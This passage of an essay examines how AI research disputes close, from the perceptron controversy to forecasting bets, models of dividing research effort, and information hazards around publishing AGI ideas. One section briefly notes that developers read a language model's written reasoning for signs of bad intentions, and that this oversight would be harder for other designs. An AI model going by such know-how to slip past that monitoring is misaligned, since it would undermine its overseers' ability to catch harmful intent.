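The experiments had been going badly before the book came out. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", meaning a part that lags behind and holds up the rest. He treats the end of the controversy separately for three research groups, which stopped for different reasons. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford found a profitable use for single-layer networks in filtering signals. The group at the Stanford Research Institute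 turned to symbolic methods and built Shakey, a robot that planned its own movements. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons with less and less support, and died in a boating accident in 1971.

Symbolic AI received more funding. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* cites testimony from Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding at the Office of Naval Research. His office supported Rosenblatt, but the defence research agency ARPA backed symbolic AI on a larger scale. Students went where there were laboratories and jobs, so the next generation of AI researchers mostly learned symbolic methods. Olazaran argues that the official interpretation itself resulted from symbolic AI's rise as an institution, with its own funding and authorities, and from its need for legitimacy.

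The theorems were still more than a pretext. In 1970, symbolic programs were solving puzzles and proving theorems in logic, while nobody could train a useful multilayer network, so a funder had fair reason to give neural networks less money. The mistake was to treat that as proof that any money spent on them would be wasted.

### The return of neural networks

Neural networks came back in the 1980s because researchers learned to train the middle layers. A perceptron's unit switches abruptly from no to yes, so a small change in one weight usually has no effect and gives no hint about which way to go. If the unit's output rises smoothly instead, calculus can trace the final error $E$ back to any weight $w$. For a weight that feeds a middle unit with output $h$, in a network with final output $y$,

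$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial w}$$

The training program then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Several people invented this method, called backpropagation. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it had little effect. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986 with experiments in which the middle units learned useful features by themselves.

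The new experiments refuted the guess but not the theorems of 1969, which are still true. Newcomers also mattered. Rumelhart was a psychologist, John Hopfield, whose 1982 paper had drawn attention back to neural networks, was a physicist, and neither depended on the leaders of symbolic AI for a career. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale in which cybernetics had two daughters, one natural and modelled on the brain, the other artificial. According to Olazaran, the revival led people to rewrite the official history too.

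The revival had faded by the late 1990s, when most machine learning researchers preferred methods that were easier to analyse and often worked as well on the small datasets of the time. A few groups carried on, with modest support from funders including the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

Their opportunity came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li had assembled. Its annual contest gave entrants 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, then tested their programs on pictures whose labels the organizers kept secret. Each program got five guesses per picture. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best conventional entry.

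An experiment largely settled this dispute. Both sides had accepted the test before anyone knew the result, the margin was too big to be luck, and other groups could train similar networks. Within about two years nearly all the leading entries were neural networks, a change that happened much too quickly for retirements among older researchers to explain it. Money had helped indirectly, because the winners trained their network on two graphics cards that manufacturers had developed for video games. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) also credits the revival of neural networks to large datasets and growing computing power.

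The 2012 ImageNet contest ended the dispute about how to recognize images in favor of neural networks, which soon succeeded in speech and translation too. The contest didn't show that intelligence can do without symbols, so Gary Marcus could accept its result and still argue that symbols are necessary.

### Why closure can be premature

A community that stops working on a method also stops producing evidence about it. If researchers give an approach a 20% chance of working and therefore nobody tries it, they will probably still give it 20% ten years later, however good it is. Their agreement may look stronger by then, because the remaining supporters have retired or moved to other topics.

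The official history then makes the closure look more justified than it was. Olazaran and another sociologist, Trevor Pinch, distinguish between how a controversy appears in a field's official history and how it appears to researchers working in the area (Triple Ampersand, 2020). A student who knows only the official version learns that Minsky and Papert proved something about neural networks, but probably not that the proof did not apply to networks with more trainable layers.

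The harm done by the closure of 1970 is easy to exaggerate. A reader of *The Perceptron Controversy*, a history posted on LessWrong, argues that neural networks could not have taken off 20 years earlier because the special hardware would have used far too much expensive silicon. This is convincing for anything like the 2012 network, but less so for backpropagation, which researchers demonstrated on very small networks in 1986. A little more funding in the 1970s might have led researchers to backpropagation sooner, though not to its most impressive uses.

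The same distinction applies to LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end. He might be right that today's models lack something essential and still wrong that nobody can add it, which is roughly the mistake Minsky and Papert made.

### A forecast about the mathematics olympiad

Researchers usually notice only afterwards that a result has ended a dispute, but Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to choose a deciding result in advance. In late 2021 they discussed whether, by 2025, an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance of gold at less than 8%, and the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years at less than 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

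In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces a comment in which Christiano pointed out that the two bettors had sometimes given the deadline as "by the end of 2025" and sometimes as "before the olympiad". He wanted to settle the bet on an AI built before the contest. A prediction market on the question eventually resolved to yes, and a reader reports that Christiano confirmed it.

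Suppose someone had thought the two men equally likely to be right about AI in general. Taking the forecasts as exactly 16% and 8%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view:

$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.16}{0.08} = \frac{2}{1}$$

Someone who started at 50% should move to 67% in favour of Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84, and they would have moved to only about 52% in favour of Christiano. They would need five independent results as strong as the gold medal to pass 95% in favour of Yudkowsky.

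Even 67% is probably too high, because it assumes that each man's forecast followed from his wider theory. Neither had spent long on the question, and Christiano said it would be reasonable not to update much. If there is only an even chance that the forecasts followed from the theories, and both theories otherwise implied 12%, the forecasts to compare are 14% and 10%. The result then moves our undecided person to 58%. One reader of the post wanted a much smaller update, from even odds to about 1.05 to 1.

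Christiano said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a sudden "hard takeoff", the main dispute between them, from 30% to 50%. Together with his 8% forecast, this implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6% if it wasn't, so he expected no gold in either case. He also thought the bet provided little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on proving theorems by machine and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

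The outcome can support either of them. Yudkowsky gave the better forecast, but DeepMind's system had come within one point of a gold medal in 2024, so someone on Christiano's side could say that progress was gradual and that he had misjudged how far along it was. The bet also compared only two people, and a reader who had posted an estimate of 30% deserves more credit than either.

### How the experts' forecasts have fared

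The participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose long debate changed few minds about the risks, were further off than Yudkowsky. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probability each group gave to four AI results that came true. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

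| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four cases are not independent, because better language models explain most of the success on all of them. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but it would count roughly one mistake, underestimating language models in 2022, four times.

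The superforecasters' caution made them more accurate than the experts on some other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more. Accuracy on the short-run questions was not associated with any particular view of the long-run dangers, so we can't use the scores to decide whose forecast of catastrophe to trust.

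The institute's newer panel has also underestimated AI. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% was five problems out of 15, and that earlier leading models had together already solved three. The forecast was too low, but solving two more problems isn't strong evidence of a leap in ability.

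By spring 2026 the panel expected faster progress. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours for the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR measured nearly that, 3 hours and 6 minutes, for one model before the survey had closed. These surprises have changed the panel's broader views only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale whose top level is the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

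The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that its panel of experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or helping substantially, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those with low forecasts thought current language models could not do it at all. Some said it would take "entirely new architectures", and several mentioned neurosymbolic systems.

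On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a proof that a smoothly flowing fluid, as the standard equations describe it, can break down in a finite time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and that another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepts the result in its headline but notes that it is controversial.

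When the International Business Times article appeared, nobody outside OpenAI had verified the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted it. A Lean proof leaves less to doubt than an ordinary one, since mathematicians mainly have to check that the Lean statement matches the institute's problem. But the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so the prize could not be awarded before September 2028. If a forecasting question required the award, a forecaster could be right about the mathematics and still lose because of the 2027 deadline.

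If the proof holds up, it is stronger evidence than the olympiad result. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance of such a proof by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less. Someone who had found forecasts of 50% and 10% equally credible would then be 83% confident in the more optimistic one. The forecasters' written reasons also connect this question to the dispute about routes to AGI, which the olympiad forecasts never did.

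The panel has no such external check for AGI itself. It forecasts 2050 as the year when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so strictly speaking it is predicting when the dispute will end.

### How a theory survives a failed prediction

A forecaster who thought language models could never solve a Millennium problem need not give up that view now. They could say the system was 10,000 agents working together, not the kind of language model they meant. A theory about AI predicts a test result only when combined with assumptions about what the system is, what it has seen in training and whether the test measures the right thing. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it well beyond physics.

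Some arithmetic shows how much protection a side assumption can give. Suppose a sceptic is 70% sure of a theory $T$, that language models can't solve problems unlike those in their training data. She assumes, with confidence $a$, that a new test contains only such problems. If both are true, the model will fail. If either is false, it has an even chance of passing. When it passes,

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid T)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } T)} = \frac{(1-a)/2}{1/2} = 1-a$$

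If she was only 60% sure that the problems were new, her confidence in $T$ should fall from 70% to 48%. If she was 95% sure, it should fall to 10%. The model's performance is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how well someone checked the test beforehand.

Blaming a side assumption is sometimes correct. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unknown planet was responsible. In 1846 observers found Neptune where he said to look. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and the fault turned out to be in Newton's theory. Both cases fit a test proposed by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged such repairs by whether they predicted something new that turned out to be true or only explained away the failure.

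By that standard, the defenders of neural networks who blamed the missing middle layers in 1969 had made a promising repair, but it took 17 years to produce results. Someone who now says that the Navier–Stokes system doesn't count as a language model should say what a system that does count won't be able to do. The same standard applies to supporters of scaling. If Amodei's date passes without AGI, he could blame a shortage of chips, but he should then say what a model will do once the chips arrive.

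### Tests that are hard to escape

The best time to examine side assumptions is before the result is known, when neither camp knows which assumption it will want to blame. Testers can write new problems after the developer has frozen the model, and let both camps inspect a sample. Both camps should also agree in advance on which software the model may use. Such an agreement would have prevented much of the argument over GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

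The exact wording of a forecast matters more than it seems to when the forecast is made. Christiano's forecast about the hardest olympiad problem came with a rule for choosing it. It would be problem 6, unless problem 3 was in combinatorics and problem 6 in algebra, in which case it would be problem 3. That exception applied in 2024. DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed, but not problem 3, and it needed more time than the contest allows. Without the rule, the two sides could have argued about whether the forecast had failed. Forecasts about FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark, had no such safeguard. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected a score of 75% by 2030, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a later revision of the problems, so new scores aren't strictly comparable with those the panel was forecasting.

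Even a well-run test is weak if both sides expect much the same result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey intended partly to track a worldview like that of *AI 2027*. Benchmark forecasts can track such a worldview only loosely, because someone can expect high scores next year and still think AGI is decades away. A similar problem limited what Yudkowsky and Christiano could bet on. Yudkowsky suggested betting on whether the world economy would double within four years before AI ended the world, which he considered more likely on Christiano's view. But if Yudkowsky was right, he could collect only shortly before the world ended.

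Researchers who disagree about routes to AGI should find it easier to pick a useful test. Suppose a supporter of language models gives a language model a 60% chance of running a household robot in 20 unfamiliar homes for a month, and an advocate of world models gives it 5%. Someone who starts out 50/50 between the two views should put 92% on the supporter's view if the model succeeds, and 70% on the advocate's if it fails. The two researchers would have to agree beforehand on whether a model that had learned from video still counted as a language model.

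## What research gains and loses when experts stay divided

Until a test like the one with the household robot settles the dispute, some AI researchers will spend years on a route that fails. This is bad luck for them but may be good for the field, because nobody yet knows which route will fail.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gives an example from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move a continent. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and later evidence showed that continents do move. Kitcher, a philosopher of science, allows that du Toit may have been irrational, but thinks geology was better off with a few people working on the theory than it would have been if everyone had dropped it.

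### Ten researchers and two routes

Suppose ten researchers face two routes, A and B, and only one of them can work. All ten agree that there is a 70% chance it is A and a 30% chance it is B. Each person on the right route has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem, and anyone on the wrong route has none. If $n$ of them work on A, the chance that somebody succeeds is

$$0.7\,(1-0.8^{\,n}) + 0.3\,(1-0.8^{\,10-n})$$

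| On A | On B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 66.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 69.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 70.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 69.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 67.2% |

When nine people are already working on A, a tenth adds only 1.9 percentage points to the chance of success, because one of the nine will probably solve the problem anyway if A is the right route. The same person would add 6 points by working on B. Even splitting the ten equally between A and B does better than putting them all on A.

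But if each researcher works on the route they think more likely to succeed, all ten will choose A. None of them has misread the evidence, but they miss the better split because each looks for the best route instead of the one where one more person would help most.

This case is an example of a more general formula in Kitcher's paper. If a route's chance of success approaches its ceiling exponentially as people join, at a rate $k$, then the best number to put on A out of $N$ researchers is

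$$n = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln(p_A/p_B)}{2k}$$

Here $k$ is about 0.22, which gives 6.9. The second term doesn't depend on $N$, so a larger field should split more evenly. With 20 researchers, the best split is 12 and 8. Even people who are confident in A should usually want some work on B. If A's chance were 85%, one of the ten researchers should still work on B.

Kitcher also considers routes that make little progress until they have a critical mass of people. If the field has enough people for only one such route, everyone should work on the more promising one. OpenAI could defend its retreat from Sora on these grounds, since Brockman said it is hard to sustain two technical lines with limited computing power. This defence is stronger for one company than for the whole industry, which has more people and chips.

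The calculation changes somewhat when researchers want to find out which of two theories is true. Suppose it is worth $u_1$ to have everyone working on the true theory, and everyone working on the false one loses the same amount. With odds of 70 to 30, putting everyone on the favourite is worth $0.7u_1 - 0.3u_1 = 0.4u_1$. Suppose a divided field would settle the question with probability $p$, whichever theory is true, and that settling it later is worth a smaller amount $u_2$. Then dividing is better if

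$$p\,u_2 > 0.4\,u_1$$

If the delay reduces the value by a fifth, division must have a better than even chance of settling the question to be worthwhile. Researchers who keep pursuing different routes to AGI therefore also have good reason to agree on tests that could settle it.

### How credit for being first can spread researchers out

Kitcher suggests that selfish researchers might divide their labour better than high-minded ones. Suppose they all want the prize for solving the problem first, and everyone on the successful route has an equal chance of winning it. With all ten on A, each has a 6.25% chance of the prize (62.5% divided by ten). Someone who moved to B alone would have a slightly lower chance, 6%, so nobody moves.

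If all 20 researchers in a field work on A, each has only a 3.5% chance of winning the prize, while the first to switch to B would have a 6% chance. Researchers keep switching until 16 are on A and four are on B, when nobody gains by moving. This raises the chance that somebody solves the problem from 69% to 86%, not far below the 90% that the best split would give.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended science's custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, and Strevens argues that rewarding only the first is an efficient way to spread researchers over different programmes, even though it seems unfair to someone who makes the same discovery a week later.

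AI companies don't fit this argument very well. A company that comes second with a good language model can still sell it, so the crowded route pays better than Strevens assumes. Felipe Romero also objects, in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), that rewarding only the first discovery discourages people from repeating one another's experiments, so Strevens's case depends on published results already being reliable.

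Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticized both Kitcher's and Strevens's models, as Weisberg explains on his page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. They object that the models assume researchers know how many others are on each route and how likely each route is to succeed, and that the results don't hold if these assumptions change slightly. Kitcher anticipated this kind of complaint and answered that scientists have a rough sense of which methods are overcrowded, and that exact probabilities are just a convenient idealization. His answer is plausible for published academic research, but less so for companies that keep their plans secret.

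If a research approach needs a critical mass of researchers, one person who switches to it achieves nothing, however much they want the prize. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can bring a whole group along. LeCun did something similar when he left Meta to found his own company.

Disagreement can also produce the split without any prize. If three of the ten researchers sincerely believed in B, they would work on it, and the field would get its 70%. Kitcher counts stubbornness and personal loyalty among the traits that can help. But too many or too few researchers may be stubborn, or they may be stubborn about a route that isn't worth pursuing.

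### When researchers learn too much from each other

People who can see one another's choices may end up agreeing for poor reasons. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three and then announces which colour they think is more common. You are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the first three people all said red. The first must have drawn at least two reds, which already cancels out your draw, and the second person's answer adds a little more evidence for red. So you say red too, and so does everyone after you, whatever they draw, which means the whole line agrees because of the first few draws. A student who joins the most popular AI laboratory because so many able people work there may be following others in the same way.

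In the marble example, people see only each other's answers. Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found that sharing evidence can also lead a group to the wrong conclusion. Four doctors can treat a disease with an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, or a new one that might be better or worse. Each uses the method they think is better, so only C and D try the new one. The new method is in fact better, but by bad luck C and D each get a result that is 1.5 times as likely if the new method is worse than if it is better. The table shows each doctor's probability that the new method is better (the last column is calculated from Zollman's figures).

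| Doctor | At the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

When they share both results, C and D drop below 50% too and go back to the old method, so nobody is trying the new one. They learn nothing about the new method by treating more patients with the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of this much bad luck is 16%. If D hadn't heard about C's result, she would have tried the new method again and might have found out that it works.

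Zollman then simulated larger groups. He gave each researcher a random starting opinion and made the new method slightly better. In every round, each researcher used the method they preferred, saw their own results and those of the people they were linked to, and updated by Bayes' rule. The simulation stopped when everyone had given up on the new method or everyone was more than 99.99% sure of it. Zollman compared fully linked groups with rings, where each person was linked only to two neighbours. The fully linked groups made up their minds much faster, but the rings were more likely to be right, because a run of unlucky results reached only a few people at a time.

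He also tested every possible network of up to six people. Groups with fewer links found the better method more often. Four of the five most reliable networks of six had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two.

### How often it helps to know less

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran these simulations with different numbers. Zollman had compared methods that worked 50% and 50.1% of the time, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank when groups were larger or collected more data per round. With 100 researchers, the fully linked group was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was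 right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

Cutting communication helps only when a few people are comparing similar methods with little data. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to ignore good data in those circumstances. Researchers could protect the group just as well by insisting on stronger evidence before they drop a theory, or by having a few people keep testing the unpopular one, and both remedies let everyone see all the results. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite work on networks where some people only want to persuade others of their own view. In those networks, more communication leads to better conclusions, which matters in a field where many experts have something to sell.

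AI has many thousands of researchers, so a little bad luck is unlikely to end work on an idea they can test cheaply. Ideas that need enormous training runs are at greater risk, because only a few companies can pay for such runs, and one or two disappointing ones could lead everyone to abandon a good approach. Zollman's result is therefore most relevant to the largest experiments, though even there a stubborn sceptic is probably a better safeguard than keeping results secret.

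A research group may do worse with both limited information and extreme initial opinions than with only one of them. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either one can keep a group considering more than one option, but that with both, its members never agree. The dispute over AGI seems to have both, since companies keep many results private and several of the best-known experts have held the same position for decades.

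In Zollman's 2025 survey of such models, the benefit of diversity depends on how hard the problem is. He compares some searches to exploring a landscape in which higher ground stands for better solutions. On a single smooth hill, anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the top, so it hardly matters whether the group spreads out. If there are many hills, people who only walk uphill can get stuck on a low one. Similarly, in laboratory experiments, limiting what people can copy from one another sometimes helps the group because they try a wider range of solutions.

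Supporters of scaling think they are on the hill that leads to AGI, whereas LeCun thinks language models are on a lower one. So the experts also disagree about how useful their disagreement is. If scaling's supporters are right, the other camps are mostly slowing progress. Someone who isn't sure should want at least some researchers on other hills, for the same reason that the worked case puts three people on B.

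### Working on a theory without believing it

In the worked case, the three people on B think A is more likely to be right, and they can work on B without contradicting themselves. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in the 1970s that pursuing a theory, by doing research to develop or apply it, is different from accepting it. Kitcher doubts that this distinction is enough by itself, because a person who wants true beliefs would seem to have every reason to pursue the theory most likely to be true. He thinks working on a less likely one makes sense only for someone who belongs to a community and cares about what the community finds out. The numbers here support him, since the third person on B adds 3.8 points to the group's chance of success but would add only 2.9 as the eighth person on A.

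Science benefits from researchers who are committed advocates of their own theories, but when so many able colleagues disagree, it is often hard to see how they could be entitled to believe those theories. In *Rational Endorsement*, Will Fleisher thinks they can endorse a theory instead, which means defending and developing it during the inquiry without being confident that it is true. In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher (2022) lists some good reasons to pursue a theory that aren't evidence for it. It may be easy to test, suggest new experiments or offer a useful analogy. In *Intellectual courage and inquisitive reasons*, he adds that a researcher might choose a theory because too few others are working on it. He regards people who pursue improbable theories for such reasons as courageous rather than reckless.

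Endorsement also solves a puzzle about the equal weight view, the view that people should move towards the opinions of peers who disagree with them. Many able philosophers reject this view, so anyone who holds it should, by its own rule, become less sure of it. In *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, Fleisher replies that such a person can keep endorsing the view and arguing for it while becoming less confident in it.

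An AI researcher could spend a career on world models while giving them a 30% chance of leading to AGI. Byrnes's neuroscience-based approach, Marcus's symbolic approach and Sutton's focus on learning from experience all suggest experiments that a language model company would be unlikely to run, which is a reason for somebody to pursue them even if scaling is more likely to succeed. Choosing research for this reason makes the dispute much less personal, because two people can disagree about the odds and still approve of each other's choice of work.

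Endorsing a route can mislead outsiders, though. An investor or student who hears someone argue passionately for a route can't tell whether the speaker gives it a 30% or a 90% chance of working, and founders in particular have little reason to volunteer the lower figure. Researchers who advocate a route could avoid this by publishing their probability that it will work alongside their argument for trying it.

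### What division costs

A divided field duplicates some work, because rival camps collect their own data and write their own software and tests. But much of the duplication in AI comes from competition between companies that agree about the route. OpenAI and Anthropic both scale language models, and each pays for its own training runs. Dividing researchers between routes reduces this kind of duplication. In the worked case, if A is the right route and all ten researchers are on it, there is a 62% chance that at least two of them solve the problem separately. With seven on A, the chance falls to 42%.

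The lack of a shared standard of progress is a more serious problem. Kitcher assumes that everyone will recognize the right answer when somebody finds it, so the three people who succeed on B can show the other seven, who then switch to B and help develop the result. But experts on AGI don't agree on what would count as success, as their different readings of Astra's puzzle scores showed, so a result that one camp considers a success may not persuade anyone in the other to switch.

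Diversity of approaches helps a field only if it eventually ends, which is why Zollman calls it transient. Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor argue in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) that arrangements for keeping different approaches alive can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that has already succeeded. Soares's advice to stop trying to convert entrenched opponents keeps several routes going, but someone still has to notice when one of them has succeeded.

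Division also affects how outsiders treat a field. A reader who commented on Soares's account of his failed conversations argued that machine learning engineers have good reason to ignore AI safety research. From a distance, they see a field that has argued over basic questions for years, has few theories that make distinctive predictions, and will carry on however well anyone criticizes one part of it. The reader guessed that researchers would eventually discard more than 80% of the field's work, even if it was typical of a young science.

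The last point is a weak criticism, because exploring several routes always means discarding most of the work. In the worked case, the three people on B have a 70% chance of having worked on the wrong route, and putting them there is still right. Another commenter disputed the claim that criticism makes no difference, saying that a good enough argument that AGI will have human-friendly values by default would lead MIRI to close. A third doubted that such an argument would be enough. But the complaint about predictions is fair. Outsiders have little time, and they have nothing to check if researchers can't say which results would prove the field wrong.

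Safety research that suits one route to AGI may be useless on another. Developers can often read the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers and look for signs of bad intentions. That would be much harder with a system like LeCun's, which thinks ahead by predicting abstract descriptions instead of words. Byrnes has argued that LeCun's design also has its own unsolved safety problem. Built-in costs, roughly a set of fixed drives, would determine what the system tries to do. LeCun expects designers to choose drives that keep it safe, but Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write drives that would make a powerful learning system pursue the goals its designers intended.

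Developers need only one route to work, but safety researchers have to be ready for whichever reaches AGI first. They can reduce the risk by working partly on methods that suit several routes, such as having outsiders test what a finished system can do. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to arrive with little warning. If he is right, safety researchers should also prepare early for the neglected routes, because waiting for experts to agree would leave them too little time.

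### Whether language models have delayed AGI

AI research may already have concentrated too much on one route. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* revisits Chollet's 2024 remark to Patel that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Chollet thought language models were useful but a dead end on the way to AGI, and that heavy investment in them was depriving other approaches of resources.

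The worked case shows how a delay of that size could arise. Suppose the 20% chance of success is for two years' work, and enthusiasm for A draws two of B's three people to A. If B is the right route, the average time to a solution rises from about four years to ten, whereas if A is right, the two extra people save less than three months. The example exaggerates the delay, since it assumes that nobody on A ever gives up and moves to B.

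It also keeps the size of the field fixed, but the boom in language models has made the field much bigger. If the field grew from 10 people to 40 while B's share fell from 30% to 10%, B would have four people instead of three. LeCun and Li have both founded companies to build world models during the boom, and much of the hardware that companies bought for language models can also train other systems. Chollet's claim holds only if the other routes lost people or money in absolute terms, or at least missed out on growth they would otherwise have had.

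It is hard to check whether they did, because companies rarely publish what they spend on each method and the same laboratory may work on several. Some signs point to concentration, such as OpenAI's decision to cut back on Sora. Opinion seems much less concentrated than spending, given that 76% of the AAAI's respondents doubted in 2025 that scaling current approaches would be enough. Many of the doubters presumably still work on language models because that is where the jobs and computers are, which is close to what Chollet was complaining about.

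But the models' record since 2024 counts against his claim. When he made it, the best models were struggling with an early version of his puzzles. They have since won gold at the mathematics olympiad and, if OpenAI's proof holds up, solved a Millennium problem. Afifi-Sabet's article repeats that no language model has come close to succeeding on Chollet's benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's 62.7% on the stricter of its two ARC-AGI-3 tests. These results make it more likely that language models, with additions, are on the path to AGI, in which case the money brought it closer. Even if they aren't, models that can write code and prove theorems may help people working on other routes.

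None of this shows how far those other routes would have got with more support. It is quite plausible that some of them were delayed, but a delay of five to ten years to AGI itself looks less likely than it did in 2024. Chollet's claim would be much more plausible if one of the neglected routes soon reached AGI using ideas and hardware that were available before ChatGPT.

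## Why some researchers withhold ideas about building AGI

Researchers who believe that a neglected route would reach AGI could most easily persuade sceptics by explaining how to make it work. If they also believe that nobody yet knows how to control AGI, they have reason to worry that the explanation might help someone build it too soon. Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from an algorithm like the brain's, is in roughly this position, since arguing well for the algorithm may lead more people to look for it. Some researchers would therefore withhold ideas even without the commercial reasons that companies have.

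### Dangerous ideas and dangerous hints

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguished several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In AI, the trained parameters of a dangerous model would be an example. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb might be enough to guide a well-prepared physicist. Even a demonstration that something is possible can help, because others then know that the search is worth their time.

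An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. People who want to cause harm have many options to look through, and anyone who points out the most promising ones shortens their search. Researchers looking for AGI face a similar search. If a new learning algorithm really led to AGI, publishing it would be an idea hazard. But a respected researcher may also point others in the right direction just by saying that some old papers deserve another look, without revealing any new idea. This hazard is harder to avoid, because a researcher can fairly easily leave an algorithm out of a talk but would find it nearly impossible to argue for a route without drawing attention to it.

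Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it didn't exist, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. Clumsy secrecy can backfire, since a rival who notices someone hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. He also warned that people have often restricted information to protect their own interests.

Experts who disagree about the route to AGI will also disagree about which ideas are dangerous. Suppose publishing an idea brings a benefit $b$ in any case, and a harm $h$ only if the route works, which the researcher thinks has probability $q$. Publishing is then worthwhile if

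$$b > q\,h$$

If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, a researcher should publish only if they think the route has less than a 5% chance of working. So if two researchers agree about everything except that chance, and one puts it at 50% and the other at 1%, the first should withhold the idea and the second should publish it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several people may have the same idea, and it takes only one of them to make it public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out what follows from this. Suppose five researchers separately find an idea that is in fact too dangerous to publish. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is

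$$1 - (1-p)^N = 1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

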